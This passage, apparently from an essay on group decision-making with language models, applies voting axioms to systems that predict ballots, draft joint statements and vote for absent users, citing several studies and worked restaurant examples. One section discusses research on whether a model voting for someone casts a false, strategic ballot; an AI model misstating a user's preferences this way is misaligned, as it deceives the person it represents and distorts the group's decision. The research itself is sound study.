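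If the model records some people's ballots less accurately than others', the process can also violate anonymity, even though the Borda count satisfies it. Suppose the model swaps the top two choices on Ana's ballot 20% of the time because of her name, and records everyone else's correctly. Thai then wins 80% of the time. If Ana and Ben each send the other's message, Ana's message puts pizza first, so a mistake can only add to Thai's lead, and Thai wins every time.

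If the mistakes come from Ana's indirect phrasing instead, that phrasing moves to Ben along with the message. Thai wins 80% of the time in both versions, so the process passes the test even though people who write indirectly still have less say than people who write bluntly. A tester can look for this by comparing how often people in different groups correct their draft ballots, but people who never check their drafts will appear to have been understood perfectly.

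When the result is close, the group may want to recheck the ballots. The model should then ask everyone, because asking only the people recorded as pizza supporters could correct mistakes that helped pizza but not those that hurt it.

### When the model fills in the ballot by itself

Confirming ballots takes people's time, so some systems instead predict how each person would vote. In *Generative AI voting* (2026), Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras tested such predictions with more than 50,000 model voters in 363 elections. The data came from three US national elections and a 2023 vote on city projects in Aarau, Switzerland. Six language models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek R1, filled in ballots from facts about each voter, such as age, political views and preferred kinds of project.

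The researchers measured agreement between each model ballot and the person's own by comparing how the two ballots ranked pairs of options. Average agreement was 84.5% in the US elections, where voters had two options. It was 28.0% in a survey vote in Aarau and 5.7% in the actual vote, where voters had many projects to choose from. Agreement fell most when the model wasn't told what kinds of project a person liked, which is a reason to ask people about the options instead of guessing from their backgrounds.

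The models' ballots also depended more on the voting format than people's did. When people voted in two formats, such as approving projects and distributing points, their ballots agreed 97.1% of the time, compared with 71% to 76% for four of the models. Majumdar and colleagues call this agreement transitivity, but it is different from the axiom of that name.

The models misjudged some voters more than others. In Aarau, they were relatively good at predicting the ballots of people who favoured projects for families, public space or the environment, and relatively bad at predicting those of people who favoured support for the elderly. In the US elections, they did better with left-leaning voters and worse with white voters. Majumdar and colleagues link these traits to psychological biases, such as judging by emotion or undervaluing the future. Their method identifies which traits predict a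 mismatch, so it gives weaker evidence about its causes.

Some of the errors cancelled out when the researchers counted the ballots, and the counting rule made a large difference. The usual rule for city budgets, which they call utilitarian greedy, funds projects in order of votes until the money runs out. The method of equal shares divides the budget equally among the voters, and each voter's share can pay only for projects that voter supports. The method starts with the most popular project and funds a project if its supporters have enough money left between them to pay for it.

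Suppose ten residents have 10,000 francs to spend. Six approve a stage that costs 9,000, and five of those six also approve bike racks that cost 3,000. The other four approve a garden that costs 3,000. The greedy rule funds the stage, which leaves too little money for either of the other projects. Under equal shares, each resident controls 1,000 francs. The stage's six supporters have only 6,000 between them, so the stage isn't funded. The five supporters of the bike racks pay 600 each and the garden's four supporters pay 750 each, so both of those projects are funded.

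If model voters replace the residents and two of them wrongly leave out the stage, the greedy rule switches to funding the bike racks and the garden. Equal shares funds those two projects with or without those errors. It would still fund the garden if the model voters missed one of the garden's supporters, because the other three could pay 1,000 each.

Majumdar and colleagues give a similar explanation for their results. Cheap projects need little support to win under equal shares, so they tend to keep winning when some ballots are wrong or missing. Agreement between the results from human and model ballots averaged 69.9% for equal shares and Phragmén's rule, a related proportional rule. This was 31.6% higher than for the greedy rule. Part of this advantage comes from equal shares funding many more projects. When the researchers counted only as many winners as the greedy rule produced, the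 advantage fell to 22.8%.

They also simulated low turnout by removing voters who seemed likely to abstain, then had models vote in their place. This restored more of the full-turnout result than replacing randomly chosen voters did. But a city budget vote has hundreds of ballots, while in a group of four one wrong ballot can decide the result, as Ana's did. And a rule that protects the overall result doesn't correct an individual's wrong ballot.

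### Whether a model voter casts a sincere ballot

A model voting for someone could also misstate their preferences on purpose. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any rule that always picks one winner without using chance, and lets at least three options win, either has a dictator or sometimes lets a voter gain by casting a false ballot. If the other three friends vote truthfully, Ben can move Thai from second place on his ballot to last. Thai then drops to 5 points, tying with pizza, and Ben has a chance of getting pizza in the lottery. If Ben's model finds such tricks and Ana's doesn't, Ben has an advantage even though the rule treats their ballots alike.

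*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model will cast a false ballot to get a winner it prefers. The test uses 600 elections with five voters and three to five options, under plurality, the Borda count, approval voting, instant runoff and Copeland's rule, which scores options by their head-to-head wins. The model is given its own true preferences and everyone else's ballots. In half the elections, a false ballot would produce a winner the model prefers, and software finds every such ballot by trying them all. The prompt has four versions: one asks the model to vote sincerely, one tells it to get the best result it can, one reminds it that honest voting matters, and one casts it as an expert.

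The paper, from June 2026, reports the design and some baselines but no results for language models, so it doesn't show how often they vote sincerely. In one baseline, a voter fills in a ballot at random. In the elections where a false ballot can help, this voter gets a better winner 22% of the time, ranging from 13% under the Borda count to 30% under instant runoff, so a model that succeeds about that often may only be making mistakes.

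Indirect evidence suggests that some voting rules are easier to exploit than others. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite an experiment by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit with more than 100,000 neural networks that had limited information about the other votes. The networks learned to manipulate the Borda count relatively easily and instant runoff only with difficulty.

A hybrid system that asks people to confirm their ballots can't prevent strategic voting, since people can lie too, but it does let them decide whether to vote strategically.

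### Models that write the options

A group that wants a joint statement on speed limits has no list of options to vote on. Several systems have a model write candidate statements and use a rule to choose among them.

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, asked small groups of people in the UK to write their opinions on political questions. A language model read these opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements. A second model predicted how much each person would agree with each candidate, based on that person's written opinion. Software then chose the statement with the highest value of

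W = [(1/n) × Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α)),

where uᵢ is person i's predicted agreement and α sets how much weight the least satisfied people get. (At α = 1, the formula becomes the geometric mean.) At α = 0, W is the average, so the software follows the additive rule. As α grows, W approaches the lowest value, as in the least-misery rule. For example, the three friends rated Thai 10, 9 and 4 and pizza 6, 6 and 7. Thai wins by 6.5 to 6.3 at α = 2, but pizza wins by 6.3 to 5.9 at α = 3.

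People preferred the chosen statements to the best opinion written by a member of the group more than 65% of the time. When the model silently left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to disagree with the statement, so individual contributions affected the result. But changing α did not reliably change people's average or lowest agreement, possibly because the 16 candidates were too similar for the rule to matter much.

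Tessler, Bakker and colleagues developed this approach further with the Habermas Machine, which they introduced in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). The study's 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes its two stages of voting. A language model writes 16 statements, another model predicts how each member would rank them, and the winner goes forward. The machine repeats this until it has four statements, which the members rank themselves. Members then criticise the winning statement, and the machine revises it.

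Both stages use the Schulze method, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. If the majorities form a cycle, the method compares chains of majorities, such as A beating B and B beating C. Each chain is only as strong as its narrowest majority. A ranks above C if the strongest chain from A to C is stronger than the strongest chain from C to A.

The final vote resembles the hybrid design, because people fill in their own ballots and a fixed rule counts them. The earlier votes rely on predicted ballots that nobody confirms, so the statement members would have liked best may never reach them.

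Chooi and colleagues also object to the Schulze method because it lets a narrow majority override everyone else. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements that people consider interchangeable and one that insults a minority. If 51% of the group slightly prefer the insulting statement, it wins. Chooi and colleagues propose letting part of the group block a statement if all its members prefer enough of the alternatives. For example, 30% of the group could block a statement if they all preferred more than 70% of the statements to it. Even 2% could block the insulting statement if they all preferred the 99 neutral ones, because their threshold is 98%.

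A single statement may also hide disagreement. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, produce a set of statements in which each opinion gets space in proportion to its support. A model writes a statement that as many people as possible in a given set would support, then predicts each person's rating of it. A fixed procedure adds the statement if it has enough supporters for its length. With 100 people and a total limit of 200 words, a 50-word statement needs 50 × 100/200 = 25 supporters. After adding it, the procedure assigns 25 of its supporters to it and continues with everyone else.

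If the model's answers are perfect, the procedure guarantees fair representation, meaning that whenever a group is large enough to be entitled to a statement and all its members would rate some statement at least θ, at least one member is assigned a statement they rate θ or higher. With imperfect answers, the guarantee covers only groups d times as large, and the assigned statement may fall up to b rating levels short of θ. Both d and b depend on the size of the model's errors.

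The organisers can run the procedure without knowing how large those errors are, but they need to know this to tell how much protection it gives. The guarantee depends on the worst error in predicting any person's rating of any statement, so average accuracy isn't enough. If the model predicts most people's ratings well but is badly wrong about a small minority, the formal guarantee becomes weaker for everyone. Boehmer and colleagues built a version with GPT-4o that outperformed four simpler methods on four datasets of drug reviews and suggestions for improving a city.

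### Agents that vote while people are away

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name where models do almost everything except count the votes. Each user has an agent that interviews them and keeps notes on their views. The agent can then join discussions on its own, write an opinion for the user, propose joint statements and rank everyone's proposals. The Schulze method picks the winner from the agents' rankings.

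The agents' opinions were more alike when they worked from their notes (average similarity 0.745) than when they first interviewed the user about the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written without an interview began with the same four words. This suggests that the model's tendencies were replacing people's views. However, the comparison includes only 33 opinions based on interviews, and similar opinions aren't necessarily wrong.

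Users can correct anything their agent writes, and a weekly email points them to the action most likely to misrepresent them. Yet only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions through the site ever revised one. The agents were probably not right about everyone else, so letting users correct a ballot is a poor substitute for requiring them to confirm it. But if confirmation is required, people who don't reply lose their vote.

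When a new statement arrives after agents have voted, the site places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents update their rankings. This step treats new and old statements differently, so the whole process isn't neutral, even though the Schulze method is.

Low and colleagues compared the site's method with nine others on ten discussions, using two models as judges. The site's statements represented users best but were often vague, scoring 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily someone could act on them. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The judges disagreed sharply about whether that model's statements represented people, which only the users themselves could settle. One judge preferred them to a simple baseline for 26% of the users with a clear verdict, and the other for 87%.

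### A model that chooses the rule

In *Consensus vs. Dissent*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile used software for the count but let a model choose the rule. Six rules each recommend a restaurant for a group. A small language model, trained on earlier survey answers, predicts how people would judge each recommendation for fairness, satisfaction and consensus, and the system uses the recommendation with the best average score.

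To test the system, the researchers asked 284 people to judge recommendations for invented groups of five. Each person saw the results of only one method. These are the average ratings, on a scale from −3 to 3:

| | Fairness | Satisfaction | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule chosen by the model | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Members take turns choosing | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Additive | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
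| Least misery | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Approval | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Majority | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Most pleasure | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The model's choices ranked first on fairness and consensus, but the evidence that they beat the best fixed rules is weak. Fairness ratings did not differ significantly across the methods overall (p = 0.068). With about 160 ratings per method, the model's lead of 0.21 over taking turns is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 0.19, even if we treat all the ratings as independent. But for groups divided into two camps, people judged the model's choices significantly fairer than those of the additive rule or approval voting. The participants were not members of the groups, and they might judge differently if they had to eat at the chosen restaurant.

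Letting the model choose the rule gives up some of the guarantees of a fixed rule. Switching between monotonic rules can violate monotonicity, as in the earlier example where Ana raised her rating of Thai and got pizza. The system also stops being anonymous if the order of the members affects which rule the model chooses. Testers would need to run the swapping tests on the model's choice of rule, even though software does all the counting.

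### What a fixed rule costs

If a group votes only on Thai, pizza and sushi, it can't choose a food hall that serves all three. The model can collect suggestions before the vote, but the list of options can affect the result. Suppose Ana and Ben want Thai and Carla wants pizza. Thai wins a plurality vote, but if the list includes two Thai restaurants and Ana and Ben prefer different ones, both restaurants tie with the pizzeria. Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze method partly because adding exact copies of an option doesn't change its result in this way, though Chooi and colleagues point out that adding near-copies still can.

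Ballots also leave out reasons. Carla may rank pizza last only because the pizzeria is an hour from her home, but people who see only her ranking won't know to offer her a lift. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a related criticism of the Habermas Machine, that people need to be able to trace and contest how a system represents them as well as endorse the final text. In a hybrid system, the model could share people's reasons, with their permission, before they confirm their ballots. This would give the model some influence again, because it could pass on Carla's reason and leave out Dev's. Publishing the reasons in people's own words would reduce this risk.

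Someone also has to pick the rule. In the group of nine from earlier, pizza is the Condorcet winner and Thai wins the Borda count, so anyone who picks the rule after seeing the ballots can choose between the two restaurants. The group should therefore agree on the rule, the tie-break and a deadline before anyone votes. A model can explain the possible rules at that stage, but its explanation may favour one of them.

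For a short list of restaurants or proposals, these drawbacks are usually worth accepting. The same ballots always produce the same count, and most of the remaining risk is errors in the ballots, which each person can check in a few seconds. The method is harder to justify when the options are long texts or whole plans, because ranking them takes effort and the best one may not be on the list.

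## Deciding whether voting axioms suit decisions made in free text

Even a hybrid design needs a list of options and a ballot from each person, and a group chat may have neither. Carla writes that she is tired and doesn't want to travel far, Ben mentions his allergy, Dev wants somewhere lively, and the model has to reply with a plan. Social choice theorists wrote their axioms for elections, so they may not apply here.

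### Why keep the axioms

The anonymity axiom is precise enough to test, unlike an instruction such as "consider everyone's views", which is too vague for anyone to show that a model has broken it. If the same messages under different names lead to a different plan more often than chance explains, the model is not treating people equally.

Axioms also don't require an agreed right answer. Dai and Fleisig (2024) make this point about reinforcement learning from human feedback in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*. In this method, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model on their judgments. Researchers in this field have mostly studied how well a system predicts people's judgments of new answers. But when people disagree, someone also has to decide how to combine their views, and better predictions don't determine how to do that.

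Another advantage of axioms is that testers can check them from outside, using only prompts and answers. This partly answers an objection by Revel and Pénigaud (2025), who argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that voting makes people's equality visible, whereas nobody can verify that a model treated every contribution equally. Testers can get some of the missing evidence by swapping contributors' names and checking whether the answer changes. But this test shows how the model usually behaves, so it can't show a participant that her message counted in a particular decision, as a recount of ballots could.

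### The options are not fixed in advance

To test neutrality, a tester swaps two options on every ballot. This isn't possible when a group of friends asks for a plan for the evening, because there is no list of options.

Listing the options first can leave out a good compromise, like the food hall in the earlier example. In an earlier paper also called *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) cite the 2016 Brexit referendum, in which voters could choose only between the status quo and a clean break with the European Union.

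Part of neutrality still applies without a list of options. If the messages mention two restaurants with the same description, the tester can still swap their names throughout. But a model that writes its own options also influences the result through which options it generates, and neutrality doesn't cover that influence.

Chooi and colleagues treat this step as a probability distribution over all the statements a model might write. They note that a neutral rule in effect gives every option equal weight, which can fail badly when there are infinitely many options. In their example, 100 people choose a number between 0 and 1, and 99 of them like only 0 while the other likes only 1. If the weight is spread evenly over the whole range, 0 and 1 have no weight, and natural extensions of many voting rules could choose a number that nobody wants.

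For open-ended decisions, the group's members therefore need to accept the source of the drafts. In experiments, Chooi and colleagues had a model write one statement from each voter's perspective, so every voter contributed equally to the pool. A tester can similarly check whether a view held by 30% of a group shapes roughly 30% of a model's drafts.

### People give reasons and needs, not rankings

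Messages contain more than a ranking, but only some axioms depend on rankings. Anonymity can apply to any kind of message, as long as needs such as Ben's allergy stay with the message when names are swapped. It also allows a model to give strong feelings more weight than mild ones, if it does so for everybody.

Reasons are harder to accommodate because they can change what other people want. Suppose one group of friends has heard that the Thai restaurant cooks with peanuts, but nobody in it is allergic. A second group includes Ben, who is allergic, but nobody in it has heard about the peanuts. Each group chooses Thai. Consistency across groups requires the combined group to choose Thai too, but once the friends share what they know, they should eat elsewhere. A good aggregator should violate the axiom here because the combined group has more information than either group had.

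Unanimity has the same weakness, because everyone in both groups may prefer Thai to pizza before the two groups talk. Testers should apply both axioms only to preferences that people hold after sharing the relevant facts. Monotonicity needs a similar limit. If Ben adds "I like Thai even more than I said", Thai should not become less likely to be chosen. But if he adds "I like Thai because it's so loud in there", Carla may reasonably change her mind.

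### Some people's views should count for more

The objection to equal weights that Bachmann and colleagues raise, that some people have more at stake, also applies when people differ in authority.

The axiom can be limited to people in the same position, which allows unequal weights but not favouritism. The tester keeps a person's role or stake with the message as a fact, like the allergy. If the manager's message favours Thai and the intern's favours pizza, the result may depend on which message is the manager's, but it must not depend on whether the manager is called Ana or Dev.

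It also moves the dispute to the choice of roles, because a role can be defined so narrowly that it fits only one person. The group should therefore decide beforehand which roles count for more. For AI systems that affect the public, Bachmann and colleagues argue that the weights should be decided democratically, for example by a council with expert advisers.

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* examines how well 26 models serve users with different authority. Its benchmark, Muses-Bench, treats the assistant's task as choosing the action a that maximises

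Σ wᵢUᵢ(a),

where Uᵢ(a) measures how well the action serves person i, and wᵢ is a weight that someone sets in advance. Hard rules also limit whose requests can override whose, and who may see what. With equal weights and the same rules for everyone, this is the additive rule, which is anonymous.

In one of the three tests, users send conflicting requests. A chief executive might tell the assistant to halt a project while an engineer tells it to continue, and the assistant should follow the chief executive. The F1 score for accepting the right requests ranged from 14.8 out of 100 for Llama 3 8B to 97.3 for Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark separately measures how accurately models carry out the requests:

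| | Choosing the right requests (F1) | Carrying them out, no conflict | Carrying them out, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 94.2% | 86.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 94.2% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 69.5 | 92.4% | 82.0% |

Even a model that nearly always recognises whose request takes priority becomes less reliable when users disagree. In another test, where all users had equal weight, the assistant had to find a meeting time that suited everyone required to attend. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 80.1% of cases. Majority support doesn't make a time correct in this task, because every required person must be able to attend.

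Testers could extend the benchmark to cover anonymity, which these scores don't measure, by swapping the names of two users with the same authority and checking whether the assistant accepts the same requests. The paper describes its fixed hierarchy as a setting of the benchmark and does not recommend it for real use. It warns that ranking people by seniority alone could reinforce existing inequalities of power, and argues that users should be able to contest an assistant's decision.

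### A model can satisfy anonymity by ignoring everyone

The reply to this objection from Bachmann and colleagues is to use several axioms together. The aggregator that always answers "Thai" violates unanimity when everyone prefers pizza.

When a model writes free text, a tester can miss that it ignores everybody's preferences. The model writes much the same plan with or without them, so it passes the earlier comparison with a generic plan.

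A better check is to have the model write a plan for each of two groups with opposite wishes, such as a quiet evening and a late night out. Both groups then see both plans without knowing which was written for whom. Each group should usually prefer its own plan if the plans reflect the groups' wishes, and will prefer it only about half the time if they don't.

### Restating the axioms for text

A model rarely writes the same plan twice in the same words, so a tester can't require that the winner stay the same, but can compare how much people would like the plans. To test anonymity, the tester might have the model write 50 plans, swap the names on the messages, and have it write 50 more. For any given message, the average rating from someone who holds its views should differ between the two sets no more than it does between two sets of 50 plans written from an identical prompt.

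Unanimity becomes a requirement that no available answer is better for everyone. Dai and Fleisig write a version for systems that give every possible text a score. They represent a text as a list of numbers a, describing its features, and a person's tastes as a list θᵢ. The person's rating is ⟨θᵢ, a⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries. A scoring system f is unanimous with margin ε if

⟨θᵢ, a − a′⟩ > ε for every person i implies f(a) − f(a′) > ε.

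The margin prevents tiny differences in wording from counting as violations, and the condition covers texts that nobody has rated yet.

Their version of Condorcet's standard is less faithful to the original, because it averages people's preferences instead of checking which option the majority prefers. Suppose three friends prefer plan A by one point each, and two prefer plan B by four points each. A majority prefers A, but the average favours B by (8 − 3)/5 = 1 point. The restated condition therefore requires B to score higher, as it would under the additive rule. A tester who wants to apply Condorcet's original standard should count how many people prefer each plan.

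Dai and Fleisig also argue that some axioms have no clear equivalent for such systems. One is the requirement that an option win if a majority ranks it first, since a scoring system doesn't have to pick a winner. This reason doesn't apply when a group has to pick one option, such as friends choosing a plan for the evening.

### Who judges what people prefer

People are the best judges of which plan they prefer, but they can't read hundreds of plans, so testers often use a model to predict their ratings. Boehmer and colleagues call such a model β-accurate if every predicted rating is within β of the true one. The tester can then be certain that Ana prefers one plan to another only if the predicted ratings are more than 2β apart. With whole-number ratings from 1 to 7 and β = 1, this means a gap of at least three points.

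Unanimity is especially hard to judge because the judge has to be right about everyone. Revel and Pénigaud cite an accuracy of 75% to 80% for Remesh, a platform for public consultation that predicts how participants would have voted on statements they didn't see. If a judge is right about each person 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it will recognise a five-person group's unanimous preference for a plan only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

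Errors may also follow a pattern. Revel and Pénigaud describe research in which predictions based only on demographic facts were more racially and ideologically biased than predictions based on long interviews. A judge might also favor the style of plans written by a similar model and predict that everyone else will too. Testers should therefore show suspected violations to the people concerned, along with a sample of cases where the judge found none.

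### When the answer can contain several statements

Justified representation is an axiom for results that can include several views, such as a report on public opinion, unlike a group's choice of restaurant. When k statements are chosen to represent n people, the axiom requires that in any group of at least n/k people who all approve of the same statement, at least one person approves of a statement on the final list. With 100 people and five statements, this applies to any group of at least 20 who approve of the same statement.

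Justified representation allows misleading lists. Boehmer and colleagues give an example in which nine of ten people hold one opinion and the tenth holds the opposite. Suppose the report can contain 200 words and each statement takes 20. A list with one statement from each side satisfies the axiom but makes the group look evenly divided. The balanced version of the axiom assigns people to statements in proportion to the statements' length, so the majority's opinion must fill 180 words and the minority's 20.

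The requirement protects only one member of each group, which may seem too weak, but Fish and colleagues show that a natural stronger version can be impossible to satisfy. The stronger version would rule out any list for which some large enough group could name a statement that all its members prefer to the ones assigned to them.

Fish and colleagues tested their method on abortion policy. One hundred US residents wrote their views, and the method produced five statements. The researchers then surveyed another 100 residents and matched 20 of them to each statement. Eighty-four said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than well represented.

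This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the axiom is why participants were satisfied. Revel and Pénigaud point out that participants in the same research liked statements written directly by a language model about as much. The method's clearer advantage is its guarantee for minorities, which holds against every possible statement if the model's predictions are perfect.

### A veto in proportion to numbers

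When the group needs a single text or plan, the blocking rule that Chooi and colleagues propose can protect minorities. It comes from the proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin introduced in the early 1980s. Formally, a coalition T out of n people blocks option a if all its members prefer every option in some set S to a, and

share of options in S > 1 − |T|/n.

The core consists of the options that no coalition blocks.

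Suppose five friends have ten restaurants to choose from, three of which are steakhouses. Three friends rank the steakhouses at the top. The other two are vegetarians, who rank the steakhouses at the bottom. A majority vote would choose a steakhouse. But the vegetarians make up 40% of the group, so they can block any restaurant if both prefer more than 60% of the options to it. Both prefer the seven other restaurants to every steakhouse, which rules out all three steakhouses.

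The other three friends can also veto any restaurant if they all prefer more than 40% of the options to it, which excludes five of the seven remaining restaurants. The core therefore contains only their two favorites among those seven, or just the first if the vegetarians also prefer it to the second.

A proportional veto protects minorities according to their size. A single vegetarian among five friends could block only her least favourite steakhouse, because she would need to prefer more than 80% of the options to it. Someone who can't eat meat needs protection however small the minority, so her diet should count as a need, like Ben's allergy.

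The core includes unanimity as a special case, because the whole group can block an option if everyone prefers another option that has some weight. With infinitely many texts, the core can be empty, because every statement is blocked if there is always a slightly better one that everyone prefers. Chooi and colleagues therefore add a tolerance ε to the right-hand side of the inequality and score each statement by the smallest ε at which nobody can block it, so a lower score means more common ground.

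They also give a simple method for finding such a statement. A model writes a set of statements, then randomly chosen people take turns removing the one they like least until only one is left. The number of statements needed depends on the tolerance, not the size of the population. For a 95% guarantee with ε = 0.1, the formula in their proof gives almost 10,800 statements, but far fewer seem to be enough in practice.

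In their experiments, GPT-5 mini played 100 voters, wrote a statement for each, and ranked all the statements from each voter's perspective. The methods they compared had data on only 20 voters, 20 statements, or both. Here are the average values of ε on abortion:

| | All voters | Conservative voters only |
|---|---|---|
| Voting rule designed for the veto core | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| Model given only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
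| Model given the statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 |
| Model given the statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 |
| Model given descriptions of the voters | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Random choice of statement | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

For the conservative group, the model did worse than a random choice unless it had descriptions of the voters. A value of 0.28 would arise, for example, if half the voters all preferred 78% of the statements to the one chosen. With all voters included, the Borda count did best among ordinary voting rules, at 0.0075, followed by the Schulze method at 0.0108. Plurality did worse than chance, at 0.0865.

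The rule was designed for the core, so it was bound to do well on a measure based on the core. The voters were also simulated, so the experiment can't show that real conservatives would reject the model's statements. It is still good evidence that the statements a model writes as common ground can suit a mixed population but fit a particular group badly.

### Is combining preferences the right goal?

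Revel and Pénigaud argue that a collective will doesn't exist independently of the procedure used to find it, because different voting rules choose different winners from the same ballots and people's answers depend on how they are asked. They compare the output of systems such as the Habermas Machine to a compass that can guide a group. They oppose using that output for binding decisions, because people can't hold a model accountable and might defer to it as a superior judge.

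They also question whether a table of predicted ratings can represent a debate, since it omits people's reasons and experiences. They would like to see whether a model could summarise agreement and disagreement without such a table, but acknowledge that the result would be harder to interpret and that more research is needed to guarantee equal attention to every contribution.

The axioms don't require a collective will to exist. They restrict the procedure, and several procedures with different results can satisfy them. Revel and Pénigaud's argument is therefore a good reason not to claim that a model that passes the tests expresses the collective will, but it doesn't justify skipping the tests. The tests could also detect unequal attention in the summaries that Revel and Pénigaud propose. Their concerns about legitimacy matter less for a dinner among friends, who can reject the model's suggestion.

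Ricci and Delić (2025), in *Widening the Role of Group Recommender Systems with CAJO*, note that no large platform had adopted software that makes recommendations to groups, despite more than twenty years of research. They argue that researchers concentrated on combining preferences, a problem with no perfect solution, and neglected the rest of the decision. They propose four roles for such software: a coach that helps the group agree on how to decide, an arbiter that keeps the discussion fair and on time, an oracle that suggests options and answers questions, and a judge that proposes the final choice.

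Their explanation for the slow adoption is plausible but hard to test. They also mention that people already make plans in messaging apps and are unlikely to move to a separate platform. Group chats with a built-in model remove that obstacle. Their judge still has to combine preferences using criteria the group has chosen, so the axioms remain relevant to that role. Anonymity is also useful for the arbiter, because a tester can swap the names in a discussion and check whether the model still tells the same speaker to let others talk.

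### Which axioms apply to which decisions

The axioms carry over to different degrees depending on what the group has to produce:

| Decision | Axioms that still apply | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Choice from a list, using ballots or ratings | Anonymity, neutrality, Pareto efficiency, monotonicity | The group must choose between consistency and Condorcet's standard |
| Choice from a list after discussion | The same four | Neutrality needs equal descriptions; Pareto efficiency and monotonicity need shared facts, as does consistency |
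| One open-ended plan or statement | Anonymity, unanimity with a margin | An accepted source of drafts replaces neutrality; the veto core protects minorities |
| Several statements of opinion | Anonymity | Balanced justified representation sets each view's share of the space |
| People with different authority or stakes | Anonymity within each role | The group sets the roles and weights beforehand |

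All of these conditions apply to one decision at a time. If three of five friends want Thai every week and two want pizza, a model can choose Thai every week without violating anonymity, neutrality, Pareto efficiency or monotonicity. For a series of decisions, Bachmann and colleagues suggest proportionality, under which a group with 40% of the members should be able to influence at least 40% of the decisions. The two friends would then get pizza about two weeks in five.
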